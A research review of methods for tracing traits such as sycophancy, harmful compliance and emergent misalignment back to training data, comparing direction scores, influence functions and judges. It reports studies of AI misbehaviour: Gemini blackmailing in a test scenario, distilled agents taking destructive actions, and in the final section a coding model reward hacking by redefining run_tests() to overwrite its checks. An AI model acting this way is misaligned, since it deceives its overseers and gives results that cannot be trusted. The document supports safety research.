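Li and colleagues measured 25.1 GB for a full gradient of Llama 2 7B, close to the estimate here. With LoRA, each uncompressed gradient took up 8 MB.

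Nautiyal used the 65,536-entry sketch on GRPO rollouts. It assigns each entry of the gradient to one of 65,536 buckets, multiplies it by a random sign and sums each bucket. Dot products between sketches approximate those between the full gradients. The typical error in a cosine is about one divided by the square root of the number of buckets, or 0.004 here. With 128 entries, the error would be about 0.09, which Nautiyal considered comparable to the signal.

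Smaller records can also make the scores less accurate. *dattri-LLM* (2026) compared a gradient method's scores with the results of retraining for three models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. Keeping 8,192 gradient entries instead of 512 improved the correlation between the scores and the retraining results for all three models but took longer.

A developer can reuse both stored activations and gradient sketches for a new trait. To reuse the sketches, the developer has to compute the new target's gradient at a matching checkpoint and sketch it the same way.

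### What a reinforcement learning run already computes

Training already includes much of the computation needed for a direction score. After the model generates a rollout, the trainer usually runs the complete text through the current model to compute each token's probability, and this forward pass produces activations at every layer. The developer only has to average the activations at the chosen layer, before the program discards them, and project the average onto the direction. For a 2,000-token rollout, these extra steps take less than a millionth as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

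These activations come from a model that changes during training. If the training objective penalizes the model for drifting too far from its starting checkpoint, as in the setup Tomihari analyzes, the trainer typically also runs each rollout through that checkpoint, so the developer can read activations from a fixed model without an extra forward pass. A run without this penalty, like Nautiyal's, would need a separate pass.

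The trainer also computes parameter gradients, but it normally sums them over the whole batch, so we can't tell from the sum which rollout taught the model the trait. Computing a separate gradient for each rollout requires extra computation, and storing even a sketch of each gradient takes more space than storing an activation.

Gradients with respect to activations are easier to separate than parameter gradients, because the backward pass computes them for every token of every rollout before it adds up the parameter gradients. A developer could project them onto the trait direction during training to get the −v · g score from the third step of the derivation. The loss in a GRPO run already includes the advantage, so the score would too. This score would not need the heuristic that substitutes an activation difference for the gradient, but it would still ignore the Jacobians.

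## Precision when the responsible data are concentrated

A direction score omits the Jacobians and the curvature of the loss, and measuring the effect of that omission requires a retraining test. Three research groups have run such tests on data in which a limited set of examples taught, or appeared to teach, the trait. All three used supervised or preference data rather than rollouts.

"Precision" can mean two things in these comparisons. *Label precision* is the share of flagged examples that belong to the flawed part of the data. Researchers can compute it only if they know which part is flawed. The *retraining effect* is how much the trait changes when researchers alter the flagged examples and train again. A developer who wants a less sycophantic model needs a large retraining effect, and high label precision does not guarantee one.

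### Four half-flawed datasets

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets: extreme political opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. Half of each dataset was flawed and half was sound. They ranked the examples with the vector filter, the projection difference, an influence function and Concept Influence, then retrained the models on subsets chosen from each ranking. Removing the highest-scoring examples should lower the trait, and removing the lowest-scoring ones should raise it. An LLM judge scored the retrained models from 0 to 100 for "evil" and sycophancy.

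For "evil" in Qwen, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. The two direction scores beat influence functions on medical advice and opinions, where the training examples resemble the test questions. They did worse on the mathematics data, where the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to find the flawed examples. One would expect this from a score without Jacobians, because a wrong sum has little in common with a cruel answer. The projection difference did better there, but the researchers still rate it less reliable than the gradient methods on such data.

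Direction scores did better on sycophancy. In Qwen, the projection difference and Concept Influence both beat influence functions on every dataset, and the projection difference was the best method on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest that subtracting the model's own response helped because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic before fine-tuning. In Llama, influence functions did worse than the direction-based methods for both traits. What a method targeted therefore seems to have mattered more than whether it used gradients, except when the training data were far from the test questions.

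Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples often made Qwen more "evil" than training on the whole dataset. With insecure code, the score rose from about 1 to about 10, according to Kowal and colleagues' summary for the research organization FAR.AI. This doesn't prove that some flawed examples have a larger effect than others. Half of the full dataset is sound, so a subset of mostly flawed examples would probably do more harm even if every flawed example had the same effect.

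The half-and-half design also makes high label precision easy to reach. Suppose a method flags 90% of flawed examples and 10% of sound ones. In a dataset that is half flawed, its label precision is 90%. In a log of 100,000 rollouts with 1,000 flawed ones, the same method flags 900 flawed rollouts and 9,900 sound ones, so its label precision is about 8%.

### Choosing safe examples from a real collection

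Kowal and colleagues also tested the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, roughly 2% to 3% of which are toxic. They ranked the examples by how much each was expected to contribute to "evil", then fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on only those ranked safest. They measured capability with MTBench, which tests how well a model follows instructions over several turns.

| Training data | "Evil" score | MTBench score |
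|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.5 | 38 |
| All of the data | 2.3 | 67 |
| Safest 5% by vector filter | 0.8 | 67 |

The model trained on the safest 5% of the data was as capable as the model trained on the full dataset, with a sixth of the increase in "evil". The simplest score produced this result, which was the best of any method.

Some of the benefit may come from training on less data, because the "evil" score generally rose with the amount of data. The test is also lenient, since a method that keeps 5% of the data only has to place the toxic conversations somewhere in the other 95%. A developer looking for the few environments that taught sycophancy needs the ranking to be accurate at the opposite end, among the most suspect data.

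### A harmful behavior in OLMo 2's preference data

Xiao and Aranguri's Goodfire study is closer to a developer's situation, because nobody planted the behavior. Preference training had made OLMo 2 7B comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction. The researchers ranked all 378,000 preference pairs with their activation direction, with an LLM judge that compared the toxicity of the two responses, and with the gradient method LESS. They then altered the top-ranked pairs and repeated the training from the same starting checkpoint.

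To measure the result, they sampled 100 responses to each of 120 prompts of this kind, which came from a public log of real conversations and had not been used to build the direction. The table shows results for the direction score, except in the last row, where they used a variant of the score to choose the source models. Each reduction is relative to a model retrained on the unaltered data.

| Change to the data | Share of pairs affected | Reduction in harmful responses |
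|---|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 8% | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs | 8% | 78% |
| Remove all pairs involving four source models | Perhaps 37% | 84% |

Removing 30,000 pairs by direction score worked better than removing 30,000 by judge or by LESS, but at the smallest removal size the judge and LESS both did better. This may be because a toxicity judge easily finds the most blatant pairs but then has little basis for choosing among the rest, since most pairs in a general dataset contain no toxic response. The judge's instructions don't seem to have been the problem, because a version that also looked for compliance with formatting instructions did no better.

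A developer who can remove only a small amount of data might therefore do better with a judge. The direction scores become more useful when the developer can remove several percent of it.

The last row uses a different kind of attribution, based on which model wrote each response. Twenty language models had written the responses in OLMo 2's preference data. For each model, the researchers calculated what share of its preferred responses ranked among the top 3,000 pairs. They then dropped every pair in which either response came from one of the four models with the highest shares. This resembles ranking training environments by tail share and removing the worst.

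Dropping four models removes far more data, so the 84% reduction is not directly comparable with the 63% reduction. If all twenty models appeared equally often, the chance that neither response in a pair came from the four would be (16/20) × (15/19), or about 63%, so dropping them would remove about 37% of the pairs. The true share depends on how often each model appears.

The researchers tried four ways of choosing the models, and each picked a different set. The best set came from a variant of the direction score that compared each pair with all 150 activation differences and kept the highest cosine, instead of averaging the differences into one direction. A pair could then rank high by closely matching a single instance of the behavior. This might suit sycophancy, which also takes several forms. But the researchers learned which set was best only after retraining, so a developer who had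 to choose one ranking in advance would probably get a smaller reduction.

### Deleting, swapping and rewriting

Swapping a pair's labels worked better than deleting the pair because swapping reverses the pair's effect on training. When a pair favors compliance over refusal, deleting it removes some training toward compliance, and swapping its labels also adds training toward refusal.

Swapping also makes errors in the ranking more harmful. If the method wrongly flags a pair about a mathematics problem, deleting the pair loses one useful example, but swapping it trains the model to prefer the worse solution. This may be why scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell slightly as the Goodfire researchers swapped more pairs, while deletion had no noticeable effect. Both swapping and deletion made the models slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

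Supervised data have no rejected response to swap in, but a developer can rewrite the existing response. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared rewriting with deletion on the same examples. They used influence functions to find the training examples that most affected whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions, and altered 2.5% of the data. In four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their responses changed the behavior in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting randomly chosen examples did.

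Repeating the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B produced the same pattern. The table shows scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where a higher score means safer behavior. The examples selected with the influence function were those predicted to support refusal most.

| Change to the training data | Selected examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 0.841 |
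| Delete the examples | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewrite the responses to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |

The influence function looks no better than random choice when the selected examples are deleted, but rewriting them clearly shows that they had more effect on the model than randomly chosen ones. A weak result from deletion therefore does not show that a method flagged the wrong data. The remaining examples may teach the same behavior, in which case removing 2.5% of the data changes little.

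Luo and colleagues also selected examples by their projection onto an "unanswerability" direction. When they rewrote the responses to discourage the model from declining to answer, this selection worked about as well as the influence function. When they rewrote the responses to encourage declining, it worked much less well, probably because many high-projection examples already contained a refusal to answer and the rewrite changed little. Removing sycophancy would resemble the first, more favorable case, since rewriting flattering responses as honest ones works against the trait that the direction measures.

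The nearest equivalent in GRPO is to correct the grader, because the model generates its own rollouts and a developer cannot usefully rewrite them in advance.

Another approach is to subtract a trait score from the reward, which avoids having to decide which examples are to blame:

new reward = original reward − λ × trait score

λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the trait score can be a projection. Bhalla and colleagues tested this penalty in preference training, with traits such as cheerfulness, overconfidence and avoidance of conflict planted in 5% of the training prompts. The penalty was more consistent than token filtering on broad traits. So even when few examples carry a trait, removing the text that expresses it may not be the best remedy. But the penalty adds any error in the direction directly to the reward.

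### A planted mixture with known labels

Rosser and Lee compared more kinds of methods on a simpler problem. They mixed 6,000 documents of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary chat documents, which do not. Each method ranked all 12,000 documents, and the researchers removed the top 6,000 and retrained the model on the rest. They then asked the retrained model eight questions, 100 times each, and had GPT-4o judge the answers.

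Two of the methods used the model's activations. The probe scored each document by its centered projection onto a logistic-regression direction. The activation-difference method measured how far fine-tuning had shifted each document's activations along the direction built from activations before and after fine-tuning.

| Method | Flawed documents caught | Flawed documents left | Misaligned answers after retraining |
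|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | None | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random removal | 50.3% | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation difference | 67.6% | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 97.3% | 163 | 0.00% |
| Removal by true source | 100% | 0 | 0.00% |

Each method removed exactly as many documents as there were flawed ones, so the share of flawed documents it caught equals its label precision. EK-FAC had slightly higher label precision than the activation difference, but after retraining, its removals left almost twice as many misaligned answers.

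The gap of 6 percentage points between the two methods is probably not due to chance in sampling the answers, because with about 800 answers per model it is roughly four times its standard error. The gap of 1.8 points between EK-FAC and random removal is about one standard error, so EK-FAC may have done no better than random removal here.

Chance in training is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gap between the methods. The researchers report one figure for each method, with no range over repeated runs, and retraining with a different seed might narrow or reverse the gap.

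### Why a method can catch fewer flawed documents and remove more misalignment

If the gap is real, it is most likely because some flawed documents contribute more to misalignment than others. Suppose 2,000 of the 6,000 financial documents are strong and contribute 2 units of misalignment each, while the other 4,000 are weak and contribute 0.5 units each. The table shows two methods, one that catches as many documents as EK-FAC did and one that catches as many as the activation difference did.

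| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed documents caught | 4,249 | 4,058 |
| Strong documents left | 1,000 | 100 |
| Weak documents left | 751 | 1,842 |
| Units of misalignment left | About 2,400 | About 1,100 |

Method B leaves more flawed documents than Method A but less than half as much misalignment. The numbers of strong and weak documents are invented. One could test the explanation by training one model on flawed documents that only Method A caught and another on the same number that only Method B caught.

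Paulo and colleagues found direct evidence of such differences. All 5,900 of their career-advice examples were wrong, so a label could not separate them. Removing the 20% that EK-FAC ranked most influential lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to about 40%, while removing the 20% ranked least influential raised it to almost 55%. Removing a random 20% barely changed it. They ran each condition with 12 combinations of seed and data order, which makes these results more reliable than results from single runs.

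They also split the examples into ten groups by influence and trained a separate model on each. The most influential tenth produced about 20 percentage points more misalignment than a random tenth, and the least influential about 20 points less. Misalignment fell fairly steadily from the most to the least influential group, so the scores were informative throughout the ranking.

In another experiment, they mixed bad advice with good advice in equal parts and compared EK-FAC with WildGuard, a classifier that scores text for harm. WildGuard separated the two kinds almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998 against 0.9171 for EK-FAC. Yet filtering by EK-FAC changed the model's misalignment at least as much as filtering by WildGuard did, presumably because the examples EK-FAC got wrong had little effect.

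How strongly a document affects training also depends on the model, which labels based on text alone can't reflect. Influence scores worked best for filtering when they came from the same model that the researchers then retrained.

EK-FAC did well for Paulo and colleagues but poorly for Rosser and Lee. One difference is that Paulo and colleagues weighted each test answer's gradient by how much more or less misaligned the answer was than others to the same question. Features that all the answers share, such as being in English or giving advice, then largely cancel. Rosser and Lee describe their target only as the model's behavior on a set of queries. If they didn't contrast answers in this way, EK-FAC could have given high ranks to documents that resemble the answers in ways unrelated to the trait.

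### When to have a judge read the text

A judge is the better screen when the flaw is visible in the text, the developer can describe it, and the log is small enough to read affordably. The planted mixture met all three conditions. The judge left 163 flawed documents among the remaining 6,000, and these were too few or too weak to produce any misaligned answers in the test.

That mixture was unusually easy to sort because risky financial advice differs from ordinary chat in subject as well as quality. But Rosser and Lee gave the judge the same general instructions they used for other behaviors, telling it to ignore a document's topic and look for patterns that might influence the model indirectly.

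Judges do worse when the responsible examples look harmless. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied two ordinary collections of instructions and answers, Alpaca and Dolly, in *DataShield*. Fine-tuning on either can make a model comply with harmful requests it used to refuse. The researchers cite earlier studies in which standard toxicity filters failed to find the responsible examples.

Researchers built a "compliance" direction by subtracting the average activation for refusals of harmful requests from the average for replies that complied. After fine-tuning, the model still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but its activations had moved toward compliance. Training on the examples that scored highest for compliance damaged safety in three models, whereas training on the lowest-scoring ones largely preserved it.

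The risky examples tended to be long answers to open-ended questions. A toxicity judge is unlikely to flag a long, helpful answer about travel or cooking, while one prompted to look for compliance might flag nearly every helpful answer in the collection. The activation direction ranks examples more finely than either judge, although response length could account for part of the ranking.

A judge is also less useful when every example has the same visible flaw, as in the career-advice data. Removing the 20% of examples with the highest WildGuard harm scores did not significantly change the misalignment rate. WildGuard's scores contained some information about influence, but less than EK-FAC's.

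If the developer with forty environments suspects the problem is praise for weak drafts, a judge is a sensible first choice, and sampling a few hundred rollouts from each environment would keep the cost down. Direction scores are worth adding when the judge finds nothing or the developer needs to score the whole log.

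## When removing the highest-scoring data leaves the trait in place

In the retraining tests so far, at least one ranking found data whose removal weakened the trait. With other traits, researchers have removed a quarter of the data and seen almost no change. One possible reason is that the trait is *diffuse*, meaning that the model learns it from weak signals across much of the data rather than from a small set of examples. It's also possible that training only brings out a habit the model already had, or that the ranking is wrong.

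### Sycophantic agreement in OLMo 3

Blank and colleagues tested OLMo 3 7B on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Every model in the study could answer these questions correctly. The researchers then challenged each answer in 11 ways, such as asking whether the model was sure or claiming that a textbook disagreed. OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 32% after preference training. The rate stayed about the same through reinforcement learning, although Yang and colleagues found a larger effect from that stage on their own tests.

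The preference data consist of about 260,000 pairs. In nearly half of them, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. This technique, called delta learning, relies on the difference in quality between the two models. For most of the other pairs, GPT-4.1 helped select the responses from a pool of 23 models.

Judged by their text, these pairs discourage sycophancy. Only 11 conversations include a user correcting a fact, and in those the chosen and rejected responses both do what the user asks. An LLM judge also read every pair and found agreement with the user's views slightly less often in the chosen responses (5.9%) than in the rejected ones (6.4%). When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, it was the chosen response just 10.6% of the time.

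The researchers then ranked the pairs with Goodfire's method, using a direction built from responses before and after preference training. In the Goodfire study, removing 30,000 pairs had cut a different behavior by 63%. Here, removing as many as 60,000 pairs, or 23% of the data, did not reduce sycophancy.

They also tried a ranking that does not use activations. It scores a pair by how much a system prompt telling the model to yield to social pressure shifts the model toward the chosen response over the rejected one. Sycophancy rose less than 3 percentage points more after training on the top 25,000 delta-learning pairs than after training on a random 25,000. With OLMo 3's own training settings, there was no difference. The method worked on an older preference collection, so faulty code is unlikely to explain these results.

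Training on random samples of the delta-learning pairs shows why deletion is so ineffective:

| Random pairs used | Sycophantic agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

About 75,000 random pairs produce as much sycophancy as the full dataset. Removing 60,000 pairs leaves 200,000, so the trait could survive even if the ranking had correctly found the worst ones. The failed removal therefore shows that the data are redundant, not that the direction scores were uninformative. To test the direction scores, the researchers would have to train one model on the highest-scoring pairs and another on an equal number of random pairs, as they did for the other ranking.

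### The teachers predicted the trait better than the examples did

The researchers had more success when they looked at which models wrote the responses. They trained 15 versions of OLMo 3 on the delta-learning prompts, each with a different pair of "teacher" models writing the chosen and rejected responses. The log ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates (R² = 0.76).

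Preference training trains a model on the differences between two sets of responses, which can include differences too slight to see in any single pair. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone produced less than half the increase in sycophancy that preference training did. Six other training methods that contrast good and bad responses all produced at least as much sycophancy as the original method.

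Some pairings suggest that the teachers' sycophancy is not the whole cause. The model had a rate of 12.5% before each of these runs.

| Chosen teacher (its rate) | Rejected teacher (its rate) | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |
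| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |

The first row uses the original pairs, and the second uses the same pairs with their labels reversed. (The paper's main text gives 35% for the first row.) Reversing the labels almost eliminated sycophancy, which shows that the model learned it from the responses, not the prompts. Reversal would be a poor remedy, though, because it trains the model to prefer a much weaker model's answers. Accuracy on the full MMLU fell from 56% to 39%, partly because the test cut off the model's longer answers.

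Qwen3-14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B, yet preferring the 14B model's responses nearly doubled the trained model's rate of sycophancy. The teacher's size or ability may therefore matter too. In the OLMo 2 pairings, where the smaller teacher is more sycophantic, the trained model's sycophancy followed the teachers' sycophancy rather than their size. In most of the other pairings, the larger teacher is also more sycophantic, so the correlation can't fully separate the effect of sycophancy from that of size or ability.

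The result also held for Tülu 3. Training on its official preference data, which came from a mixed pool of models, lowered sycophantic agreement from 11.4% to 7.0%. When the researchers kept the prompts but had the two original Qwen teachers write new responses, the rate rose to 27.0%.

### Ordinary habits of a chat model

Rosser and Lee had similar trouble with seven habits that OLMo 3 7B shows after SFT. These include using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, telling upset users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. To make repeated retraining practical, they trained a LoRA adapter on about 25,000 documents, or 1% of the SFT data. They ranked the documents for each habit with a probe, activation differences, EK-FAC and an LLM judge. All four methods had found most of the flawed documents that the researchers planted in a data mixture.

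Removing the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced refusal, but for the other habits it generally worked no better than removing documents at random. Removing the top 25% helped little more. References to ethical frameworks fell after filtering with the probe, but that training run seems to have failed, because the model scored about the same as it had before SFT on every other habit too.

The result for validating feelings is especially surprising. Only about 0.2% of the documents combine the word "valid" with a word like "feelings" or "concern", so removing 10% of the documents could have removed all of these. The model still told users their feelings were valid just as often.

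Next, the researchers trained models on coding problems alone or on reasoning and science problems alone, but almost all the habits still appeared. Bold text and validation of feelings were weaker after this narrow training, and refusal did not increase. Refusal came back when the coding data also included the 25% of documents that the probe or the judge had ranked highest for refusal. Refusal therefore depends on documents that a ranking can identify, while many of the other habits appear after training on almost any data.

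Rosser and Lee think the model had mostly learned these habits before SFT. OLMo 3's mid-training uses mathematics, code, instruction and reasoning data, some of which resembles the later SFT data. They found most of the habits in the mid-trained model when they started its answer with "Okay," or counted only its usable answers. When they repeated the experiments starting from the checkpoint before mid-training, filtering was somewhat more effective, and models trained on a narrow subject had fewer of the habits that full SFT produced.

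This explanation doesn't account for the habit of validating feelings. Their tests suggest that SFT did teach the model this habit, yet filtering failed to remove it. The scaled-down training also makes small effects hard to detect. The resulting model gave a usable answer in the role of an assistant only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3, and models that scored lower on a habit were often worse assistants overall.

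### Replacing responses instead of dropping prompts

In June 2026, the company's interpretability team published Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?*, an informal study of three traits in Gemini 3 Flash. The model expresses distress when a user repeatedly calls it wrong, doubts that the year is really 2026, and resorts to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The team considered seven reasons why filtering might fail to remove such traits:

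- The filter misses mild examples, and the model generalizes from them.
- The model learns *subliminally*, picking up the trait from unrelated text by a teacher that shares its initial parameters.
- Pretraining taught the model what "Gemini" is like, and SFT data that identify it as Gemini bring out the rest of that persona.
- The SFT data as a whole fit an assistant that has the trait, even without the clearest examples.
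- The SFT prompts don't cover situations like the test, so the model falls back on habits from pretraining.
- Certain prompts cause odd generalization even when the responses to them are faultless.
- Pretraining fixed the trait, and no SFT data would remove it.

The team took 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data and gathered several sets of responses to them. One set was OLMo 3's original training data, written by two other open models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote another set. The team then trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set.

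Date confusion and blackmail persisted after training on Gemini's responses but not after training on the other sets of responses. The prompts and the pretrained model were the same each time, so neither could be the main cause of these two traits. Subliminal learning is also unlikely, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash do not share initial parameters. Distress, however, fell when the prompts changed and depended little on the teacher. The team doubts the simplest "Gemini persona" explanation, because a single persona would be expected to carry all three traits together.

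The blackmail result is harder to interpret. OLMo 3 itself rarely identifies the opportunity to blackmail, so its low blackmail rate may reflect limited ability. Gemini trained on OLMo's data identified the opportunity only slightly less often than the other versions but was the least likely to act on it.

The team then looked for the responses that caused the date confusion. The Gemini or OLMo response mentioned a date on 734 of the 10,000 prompts. The table shows how treating these prompts differently from the rest affected date confusion.

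| The 734 date prompts | All other prompts | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini responses | OLMo responses | Present |
| OLMo responses | Gemini responses | Absent |
| Dropped | Gemini responses | Present |

Dropping the 540 prompts that led to role-play also had almost no effect on blackmail, but replacing Gemini's responses with OLMo's removed the behavior. The team suggests that Gemini blackmails because it readily role-plays, and that training on its responses passes on this tendency.

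Dropping a prompt removes one source of the trait, but the model still generalizes from the remaining Gemini responses. Replacing the response is a larger change because it also shows the model another way to behave in that situation. Luo and colleagues likewise found that rewriting examples revealed an effect that deleting them did not.

### Documents that activate a feature without teaching the behavior

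Text that scores high on a direction may also fail to teach the behavior that steering with that direction produces. Vetter and colleagues started with 23 sparse-autoencoder features that had caused misaligned answers when added to a model's activations. They averaged each feature's activation over each of a million web documents and read the documents that ranked highest. Many concerned fictional villains, domination or coercive control, while others had little in common except sarcasm.

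Training a model on a feature's top 1,000 documents made that feature more active in 21 of the 23 cases, so the ranking found text that moved the model in the expected direction. To test for emergent misalignment, the researchers turned the documents for three of the features into prompt-response pairs, cleaning up the text but keeping its content and tone. The highest rate of misaligned answers after training on these pairs was 4.6%, in a run where 32% of the answers were incoherent.

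The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini write new pairs inspired by the same documents. In Gemma 3 27B, these produced misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. Pairs inspired by random documents produced misaligned answers up to 4.0% of the time in the same model at the same learning rate. The subject matter therefore contributed to misalignment, but only in text that a model had written as an assistant's reply.

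The study shows that a direction can pass the steering check and rank sensible-looking text first, yet training on that text can increase the feature's activation without producing much of the behavior. GRPO rollouts may be less prone to this problem because they are already model-written replies. The risk is greater when a developer uses one direction to compare rollouts with human-written documents. The study did not test removal, and the researchers did not know whether the models had ever trained on the documents in the study.

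### Telling the explanations apart

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) shows how weak signals can add up. The researchers told a teacher model to love a certain animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on them. The copy came to prefer the same animal, and its activations shifted in nearly the same direction as the instruction had shifted the teacher's. The gradient from the number data had only a small component along this direction, but it was consistent, so it accumulated over training. The preference transferred only when the researchers trained a LoRA adapter, so full training may behave differently.

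Filtering by meaning can't catch such signals. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) used a teacher that preferred destructive actions, and an LLM auditor found only one of 1,200 filtered agent episodes worth removing. Students trained on the rest took destructive actions 41.8% of the time, compared with 35.5% for students trained on all 1,200. With one random seed, removing that episode coincided with a rise from 8.8% to 27.8%, so a developer could easily mistake variation between training runs for the effect of a filter.

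If training instead elicits an existing persona, the trait should appear after a little training on many kinds of data and depend less on who wrote the responses. OLMo 3's sycophancy shows some of both patterns. It grew steadily with the number of preference pairs and changed with the teachers. But when the user named a specific wrong answer, the model already gave in about 97% of the time before preference training, so that training may have made an existing habit easier to trigger.

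The direction itself may also be poor, particularly for sycophancy. For their second ranking, Blank, Ying and colleagues chose a system prompt that told OLMo 3 to yield to social pressure, which raised answer switching by 16 percentage points. When they later told the model it was "extremely sycophantic", switching rose by only 0.8 points. A persona vector built from that instruction might therefore contain little of the behavior they were measuring.

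The table shows what each explanation would predict in its simplest form.

| Test | Weak signals throughout | Persona already present | Poor direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on larger and larger random samples | The trait grows steadily | The trait appears early and levels off | No clear prediction |
| Train on top-ranked data and on equally large random samples | Little difference | Little difference | Little difference, but a better ranking finds one |
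| Have another model write the responses | The trait changes | The trait mostly stays | No clear prediction |
| Add known examples of the trait to the data | They rank high | They rank high | They rank no higher than other data |

More than one explanation can be true of the same trait. Coding problems could bring out an assistant persona, or each solution could carry a weak trace of the habits of the model that wrote it, a possibility Rosser and Lee also raise. Having a different model write the solutions would help separate the two effects.

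In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) used a more detailed version of the second test. They ranked number sequences by their estimated contribution to an animal preference, divided the ranking into ten equal parts and trained a separate model on each. If a few sequences are responsible, the top tenth should produce most of the effect and the middle tenths should differ little. If the ranking is uninformative, all ten should give similar results.

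In Qwen2.5-3B, the effect for a preference for dogs fell almost steadily from the top tenth to the bottom. The pattern was weaker for elephants, and in OLMo 3 7B most rankings of whole sequences were useless. Ranking individual tokens worked better. In the dog experiment, training on only the top 10% of tokens ranked by EK-FAC reproduced the full effect. A trait can therefore look spread across examples when each example contains a few important tokens, because averaging the scores over the example hides them.

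### Testing whole environments

The average score over an environment can be informative even when single rollouts are too noisy to rank. Suppose the advantage-weighted scores average 0.05 in a biased environment and 0 in a neutral one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. If the scores are normally distributed, a rollout from the biased environment scores higher than one from the neutral environment only about 51.4% of the time. But the average of 10,000 independent rollouts has a standard error of 0.01, so the biased environment's average would be five standard errors above zero.

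Averaging cancels only random error. If the direction partly measures length, a larger sample makes the average score more precise but doesn't remove the length bias. The developer still needs to train on whole environments to check the ranking.

Results from preference data suggest that testing whole sources can work. Training OLMo 3 on only the delta-learning pairs gave a sycophancy rate of 38.1%, compared with 21.1% for only the GPT-judged pairs. This comparison showed which half of the data contributed more to sycophancy, which removing 60,000 individually ranked pairs had not done. In the Goodfire study, dropping all pairs that involved four source models cut harmful compliance by 84%.

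The developer with forty environments could start with a short training run on each one alone, using the same number of updates and at least two seeds. Unlike leaving out one environment at a time, this can reveal a trait that several environments teach. If the writing environment produces much more sycophancy than the rest, it is a likely source. If mathematics with a sound grader produces just as much, the cause is more likely to be an existing persona or something the environments share.

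The developer can keep a suspected environment's prompts and correct its grader. Unlike deleting the environment, this also gives the model practice at answering those prompts honestly.

Adding up the influence scores of single rollouts is not a safe substitute for these runs. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that the sum treats each example's contribution as independent. It therefore ignores redundancy between examples. In *GUDA*'s tests on a small image dataset, two gradient methods predicted the effect of removing whole groups less accurately than plain image similarity did.

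The developer should also measure the trait before reinforcement learning begins. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* found that pretraining and SFT together seemed to cause most of the safety-relevant traits it examined in Gemini, although the team does not assume this holds for other models. If the starting checkpoint is already as sycophantic as the final one, the environments are unlikely to be the main cause.

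A trait learned in one environment can also spread to other data before anyone finds the source. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI removed the reward that favored these words and filtered training data containing them. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

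## Tests on reinforcement learning rollouts

The comparisons of screening methods so far all used data that existed before training began. With GRPO rollouts, a developer can also act on a score immediately, by excluding the rollout from the update or lowering its reward. Most tests of activation scores on rollouts have done this, so they measure whether the scores can keep a trait from developing, not whether they can identify the rollouts that taught a trait the model already has. The main test of identifying those rollouts used gradients.

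### A coding model that overwrites its tests

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems with a loophole. Each prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will check the solution. If the model defines its own function with that name, its version replaces the real tests. Code that compiles earns 0.5 points and passing the tests earns another 3, so a wrong solution with an empty test function earns as much as a correct one.

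The researchers trained the model for 400 updates with each of ten seeds, without prompting or fine-tuning it to cheat. They counted a run as hacked if rollouts that exploited the loophole came to outnumber correct ones or if the model's answers collapsed. Without any intervention, all ten runs counted as hacked.

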